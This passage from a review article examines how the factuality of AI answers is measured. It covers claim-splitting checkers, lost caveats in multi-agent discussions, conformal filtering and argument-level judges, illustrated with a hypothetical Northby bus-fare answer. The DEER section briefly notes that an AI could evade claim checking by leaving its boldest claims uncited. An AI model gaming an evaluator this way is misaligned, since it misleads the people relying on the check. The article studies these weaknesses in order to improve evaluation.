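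The count may also miss some serious errors. An investment practitioner who read individual memos found claims about events after the end of the quarter. The program tended to label these claims "unverified" because no sentence in the documents contradicted them. Luo and colleagues warn that a memo's entire outlook can be based on such a claim.

Human reviewers agreed with the checker on 94% of a sample of 200 claims it had labeled "contradicted". For claims labeled "verified", the paper has unfilled placeholders instead of audit results, so it gives no estimate of how many errors the checker accepted.

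### When the caveats disappear

A set of true facts can also become misleading when some of them are left out. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026; not the group behind MuRGAT) studied this in discussions between AI agents. They used 710 personal dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the poster was in the wrong.

GPT-5 split each story into 12 to 16 atomic facts on average and marked as critical any fact whose absence could change someone's answer. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned position, yes or no. The agents discussed the question for three rounds and were told to keep their facts as far as possible. After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts still appeared in what they wrote.

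In one dilemma, a woman and her boyfriend have booked a trip abroad, but his passport has expired. She plans to say nothing and go alone if he doesn't renew it in time. She has already reminded him several times, and they have argued about it. A summary that includes her plan but omits the reminders makes her look much worse, even though everything in it is true.

By the end of the discussions, between a fifth and nearly three-quarters of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's statement, depending on the model and on which agents could read each other's messages. Much of the loss came from the discussion. On the news stories, the share of critical facts kept by GPT-4.1 agents fell by 19 percentage points when each agent revised its text alone, compared with 68 points when all the agents talked to each other. The surviving facts were more abstract than the lost ones, so specific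 details seem to have been lost first.

Wan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the full list of facts and the list of survivors. They asked whether the survivors alone would probably give a reader a significantly wrong understanding of the story. These are the percentages of cases in which GPT-5 answered yes:

| Facts that survived | Round | Dilemmas | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| With at least one agent | 1 | 31.0% | 33.9% |
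| With at least one agent | 2 | 52.8% | 49.3% |
| With at least one agent | 3 | 64.5% | 58.4% |
| With every agent | 3 | 97.2% | 89.8% |

The first three rows are more informative because their rates rise as more facts disappear. The rate for facts that every agent kept was already about 90% or higher after the first round and hardly changed. There can't have been many facts that every agent kept, and almost any story becomes misleading if someone tells only one or two pieces of it.

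The agents dropped the facts without being told to, but the setup was artificial. People don't usually give a chatbot a third or half of the relevant facts and tell it which side to take before asking for its opinion. The rates also depend on what GPT-5 classified as "significantly" wrong. Ordinary summaries also omit facts, so it would help to know how often GPT-5 would classify a careful human summary as misleading.

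The researchers also tested whether the discussions led to wrong answers. They chose 100 dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed on the answer and a single model with all the facts got it right. After discussion, the majority of the agents gave the wrong answer 19.2% of the time. Lost facts probably contributed, but some agents were assigned a wrong position at the start and may simply have persuaded the others.

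### How often does this happen?

None of these studies measured how often answers with only supported factual claims still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. To measure that, researchers would need to take a random sample of ordinary answers, check every factual claim, exclude the answers with any unsupported claim, and judge whether the conclusion follows in the rest.

The published rates can't tell us, even roughly, how often a report with no factual errors has an overstated conclusion. Suppose that of 1,000 reports, 500 have an overstated conclusion and 400 have no errors in their individual facts. The 500 could all be among the 600 reports with factual errors, or they could include all 400 without any. The smoothing study gives something like the share with overstated conclusions, and the memo study gives something like the share without factual errors for a different kind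 of text, but nobody has measured how much the two groups overlap.

MontageLie can't show how often true parts add up to a false whole, because its designers decided how many texts would be false. Each source has two true texts and eight false ones, counting paraphrases. MontageLie is still the best evidence that checking facts separately can miss a false story completely.

One likely reason the rate is missing is that checking claims takes a long time. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert work to label 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each. At that pace, checking the 200 claims in a single report would take about 85 hours, not counting the time needed to check its conclusion.

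## How can the whole answer be checked, and how should the share be reported?

Few answers will ever be fully checked by hand, so researchers have built automatic methods to recover what is lost when an answer is split into claims. Some repair the list of claims, some delete conclusions left without supporting reasons, and others check the argument separately from the facts.

### Repairing the list of claims

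*VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from TriQua's, first examines what SAFE loses when it splits an answer into claims. Four annotators read 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from chatbot answers and found that about 13% were incomplete. Half of those had lost a condition. For example, one answer said the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared, and SAFE's claim left out the condition about demand. On average, each answer also contained 1.24 connections, such as causes or sequences, that no claim captured.

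The VeriFact tool repairs SAFE's list of claims before checking it. A program compares the words in the answer with the words in the claims and marks any text that no claim uses. Three language models then assess whether the unused words express a connection (a sequence, cause or condition) and whether any existing claim is incomplete. If any of the three flags a problem, a model rewrites the claim or adds a new one. Together, the three models caught 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing connections that people had found.

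The researchers tested VeriFact on answers chosen because they contained many such problems. With VeriFact, 22.5% of claims were incomplete, compared with 56.7% for SAFE, and the number of missing connections per answer fell from 1.22 to 0.76. GPT-4o counted these problems and was also one of the three models inside VeriFact, which could have made the results look better than they were. But a version without GPT-4o did nearly as well, with 26.3% of claims incomplete and the same 0.76 missing connections per answer.

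Incomplete claims tend to make an answer look better than it is. When people completed such claims by hand, the verdict changed for 24.9% of them. Far fewer claims were rated "supported" and many more were rated "contradicted". In *DnDScore*, adding context had the opposite effect, probably because those claims were missing names more often than conditions.

If a tool lost the causal claim when it split the third sentence of the Northby answer, VeriFact could detect the unused "because" and restore the claim. But it can restore only connections stated in the answer. The Northby answer doesn't explain why its figures justify ending the service, so there are no unused words from which VeriFact could restore that connection.

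*DecMetrics* tests more directly whether splitting has lost anything. It merges the claims and has a model estimate the probability that the merged text entails the original, which is the direction researchers usually leave unchecked. It also measures the share of claims that the original entails, and how much the claims overlap. For overlap, it groups two claims together if either entails the other, then calculates

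−Σ P(g) log P(g),

where P(g) is the share of claims in group g. Nine claims that don't entail one another score log 9, or about 2.2, while nine versions of the same claim score 0.

The first test is weak because of its training examples, which came from 180 Wikipedia summaries. The examples of complete splits were full lists of claims in shuffled order, and the examples of incomplete splits were the same lists with some claims removed. The model therefore learned to detect missing facts, but its training included no examples in which every fact survived and only a "because" disappeared. It also learned to accept facts in any order, although MontageLie's stories are misleading because they present facts in a false order. Its accuracy was 99.1% on test lists made in the same way, but only 72.0% on a standard entailment test where ordinary models scored 81% to 94%.

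*DecMetrics* also used the three scores to train a small model to split claims. All seven judges were less accurate when checking the claims this model produced than when checking the unsplit text, by 0.1 to 6.6 percentage points. The paper attributes the drop to its rule for combining verdicts, which rejects the whole text if any claim fails.

### Keeping a step only with its reasons

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) describes an earlier method, which deletes the claims a model is least sure of until the rest are probably all true. This can delete a step that later steps depend on. In one math answer, the method deleted the second of two expressions for a slope but kept the next step, which began "Setting these equal".

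Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, set a stricter standard. A list of claims y₁, …, yₙ is coherently factual if, for every i,

yᵢ is deducible from y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, the question and the accepted background knowledge.

One language model splits the answer into claims, and another draws a graph of which claims depend on which. Each claim gets a risk score based on how rarely it appears in five other answers to the same question. The program removes every claim above a risk limit, along with any claim that depends on a removed one. It sets the limit using answers that people have already checked. If the user tolerates an error rate of α, a new answer will be coherently factual with a probability of at least 1 − α, provided it resembles the checked ones.

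On competition math problems, about 90% of the filtered answers were coherently factual, and the method kept close to 80% of the claims. But with a 10% error rate allowed, only 64% of the error-free answers contained a correct final answer. Filtering had presumably removed the final answer from the other 36%, since an error-free text can't contain a wrong one. The filtered answers were still useful as a starting point. When a model completed them, its error rate was 10.9%, compared with 16.6% after the older kind of filtering and 28% when it started from nothing.

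If Northby's passenger count for 2025 were wrong, this method would also remove the fall in ridership and the cost per passenger, whereas the older method might keep both. Even if all six facts were right, this method should still remove the cause, the opinion and the advice, because none of them can be deduced from the facts. The council would be left with an accurate answer but no advice on what to do about the bus.

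The method suits proofs better than ordinary answers. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw graphs for biographies, the results were nonsensical, because the facts in a biography rarely depend on each other. The method also assumes that a conclusion that follows from some facts will still follow when we add more true ones. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) applies the idea to scientific writing and calls this assumption reasonable there. It is reasonable for strict deduction, but much scientific reasoning isn't deductive. For example, if we learn that roadworks stopped Northby's bus on ten Saturdays, the earlier facts remain true, but the case against the fare rise gets weaker.

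### Judging the argument separately

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided a practical argument into a claim, the grounds for it, and a warrant, the rule that connects the grounds to the claim. Northby's recommendation has grounds, such as the cost of $15 a passenger, but no warrant. One possible warrant would be "The town should not spend more than $12 a passenger."

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) used this model to compare pairs of AI research reports on the same question. It covered eight aspects of a report's logic, including whether the report has enough evidence, makes its warrants explicit and limits its conclusions properly. For each aspect, a language model listed specific things to look for in the two reports, and three trained experts then chose the better report. Agreement between the experts (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.37 without a list and 0.71 with one. On warrants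 alone it was 0.73, so people can judge warrants fairly consistently if they know what to look for.

Language models were less reliable. Zhao and colleagues trained their own judge, which chose the same report as the experts in 73% to 75% of pairs. They also damaged the logic of some reports to see whether judges would still prefer them. OpenAI's o3 often still preferred reports with missing warrants, and the researchers suggest that it filled in the missing reasoning itself. Judges also tended to prefer the longer version of a report when the logic was the same.

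ReportLogic shows only which of two reports has the better argument, not whether either conclusion follows. The two opposite Northby answers would probably tie, since neither gives a warrant. ReportLogic also doesn't check facts, so a report that argues clearly from invented figures could win.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores both the argument and the claims of a report. A language model grades each report from 1 to 10 on each of 101 criteria, using an expert's notes on what a good report on that topic should contain. Separately, a program extracts the report's claims and compares them with the report's sources. If a sentence has no citation, the program looks for an earlier sentence that the uncited one depends on and uses that sentence's citation.

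Three of the models in the study wrote reports with and without web search. The scores below are for the soundness of the analysis, the accuracy of the sourced information, and the average of all seven dimensions:

| Model | Web search | Analysis | Information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 5.70 | 2.27 | 5.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 5.14 | 6.92 | 6.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 6.21 | 2.11 | 5.89 |
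| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 6.05 | 5.57 | 6.62 |
| Qwen3-235B | No | 5.32 | 1.14 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 4.44 | 5.10 | 5.50 |

With search, all three models wrote reports with better sources but weaker analysis. The average rose each time, so anyone who saw only that number would not know that the analysis had become weaker. This is good evidence for reporting the two results separately.

The analysis scores depend heavily on the experts' notes. When language models had the notes, the correlation between their scores and experts' scores averaged 0.73, close to the 0.81 between two experts. Five language models given the detailed list of points without the notes agreed with each other less than when they had no list at all. An expert therefore has to write notes for every new topic.

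DEER's rule for selecting claims also skips some claims that could be checked. One of its examples is the claim that new solar panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. An engineer could test this, but the program doesn't check it because nothing in the report leads to a source for it. An AI could therefore avoid this check by making its boldest claims without citations.

### Asking one judge about the whole answer

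A simpler approach is to give a model the entire answer and ask for a verdict. On MontageLie, this worked almost as well as DoveScore's separate check of the order of events. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared judging whole answers with splitting them into claims, using the same models and similarly detailed instructions. Each judge saw a question and a reference answer, and graded another answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported.

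Splitting the answer into claims worked badly when the problem was an omission. A list of the answer's claims doesn't include what the answer leaves out. Some answers gave only half of what the reference contained. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of these as partial when it split the answer and 46.5% when it judged the answer as a whole. It recognized the most, 87%, when it split the reference and looked for each piece in the answer. For answers that repeated common misconceptions, splitting did at least as well as whole-answer judging with all four models.

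The ranking also depends on what the verdict means. Zhang labeled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted some that were correct but incomplete. By those labels, splitting the answer did slightly better than judging it whole. The tests also had a reference answer, which Northby's council doesn't have. They didn't cover whether a conclusion followed from its reasons.

The main drawback of a whole-answer verdict is that it is hard to audit. A verdict of "partially supported" on the whole answer gives a reader little to look up, but if a judge rejects claim 4, the reader can check that decision against the town's accounts.

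As a partial remedy, the judge could quote the conclusion, list the claims the conclusion relies on, write down the premise needed to connect them, and note whether the answer states that premise. For Northby, the judge might write that the advice relies on the cost and the fall in ridership, and needs an unstated premise about how much the town should spend. A council member could then dispute that premise. This would also make it harder for a judge to fill in missing reasoning unnoticed, though someone would need to test whether it works.

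### What should a report of the share include?

There is no agreed standard for reporting a checkable share. Taken together, the experiments suggest that a report should give:

1. The unit, and the counts as well as the percentage.
2. The selection rule, preferably in the exact words the tool received. Liu and colleagues, for example, print TriQua's instructions, which ask for claims that an outside fact-checker could in theory verify and exclude pure advice.
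3. Everything the tool discarded before counting, including answers in which it found no claims.
4. How the tool added context, and whether the context came from the answer, a search or the model's memory.
5. What it did with duplicates and with claims that follow from others.
6. The share at two or more levels of granularity, such as sentences and claims.
7. A separate verdict on whether the conclusion follows, with any missing premise written out.

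Amatya and colleagues already propose part of this for the supported share. They recommend publishing claim counts, how often a model declines to answer, and scores that take relevance into account. Their results show how much the share can depend on the way answers without claims are counted. One training method left a model giving very short answers. The model's supported share on general questions was 10.1% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78.1% when they were left out, which implies that only about one answer in eight contained a claim.

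About two-fifths of the long answers in their tests contained claims that were true but didn't address the question. Removing such claims lowered the supported share by 4 to 7 points for biographies and 11 to 15 points for general questions. These drops are probably too large, because the human reviewers agreed with only 55% of the removals they checked. Publishing the share both with and without these removals would be sensible.

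Even with a full description of the method, someone else may get a different share. When Amatya and colleagues ran the same extraction twice on the same answers, the two lists of claims were identical less than half the time. A careful report would therefore include the results of several runs.

A small manual audit can also show readers how well the splitting worked. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims from 15 answers. They found that one misstated the answer and 13 were unclear on their own. They also found three claims that the tool had missed. Most research teams could do an audit of this size, although these researchers didn't check whether the claims had lost any connections.

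Reporting the share at two levels of granularity lets a reader see how much the choice of unit matters. If the two shares are far apart, the reader knows not to rely on either one alone.

For the Northby answer, the whole report could fit in a paragraph:

> Town records could settle 6 of the 9 claims (67%). By sentence, the share is 2 of 5 (40%) if everything in a sentence must be checkable, or 3 of 5 (60%) if one checkable part is enough. The count includes opinions and advice. The checker replaced "it" and "the fare" with what they refer to, and assumed that "January" means January 2025. Two of the six checkable claims follow from others; without them, the share is 4 of 7 (57%). The recommendation does not follow from the checkable claims alone. It also depends on a premise about how much the town should spend, which the answer doesn't give.

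### The Northby answer, counted eight ways

The table compares each way of counting with the baseline of nine claims.

| Share | Count | Method | Difference from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 1 | The whole answer is one unit, and everything in it must be checkable | Artifact of the unit |
| 33% | 3 of 9 | Nine claims in the answer's own words, with no context added | Real, if the checker sees only the claims |
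| 40% | 2 of 5 | Sentences in which everything is checkable | Artifact of the unit |
| 60% | 3 of 5 | Sentences in which anything is checkable | Artifact of the unit |
| 67% | 6 of 9 | Nine claims with context added | Baseline |
| 77% | 10 of 13 | Four trivial claims added | Artifact of padding |
| 86% | 6 of 7 | Opinion and advice removed | Artifact of filtering |
| 100% | 6 of 6 | Opinion, advice and cause removed | Artifact of filtering |

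In every row except the 33% one, a checker with the town's records could settle the same six facts. The 77% row adds four claims, but confirming the original six also confirms those. The filters behind 86% and 100% only remove claims that the records couldn't settle, so they don't make anything easier to check.

The difference between 33% and 67% is real for a checker who gets the claims one at a time and can't tell what "it" refers to. A checker who can read the whole answer could settle all six claims in both cases.

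Missing records can also produce a share of 33%, as they did for the checker who had only the 2025 passenger count and accounts. That checker needs more documents, while a checker who got the same share without added context needs clearer wording.
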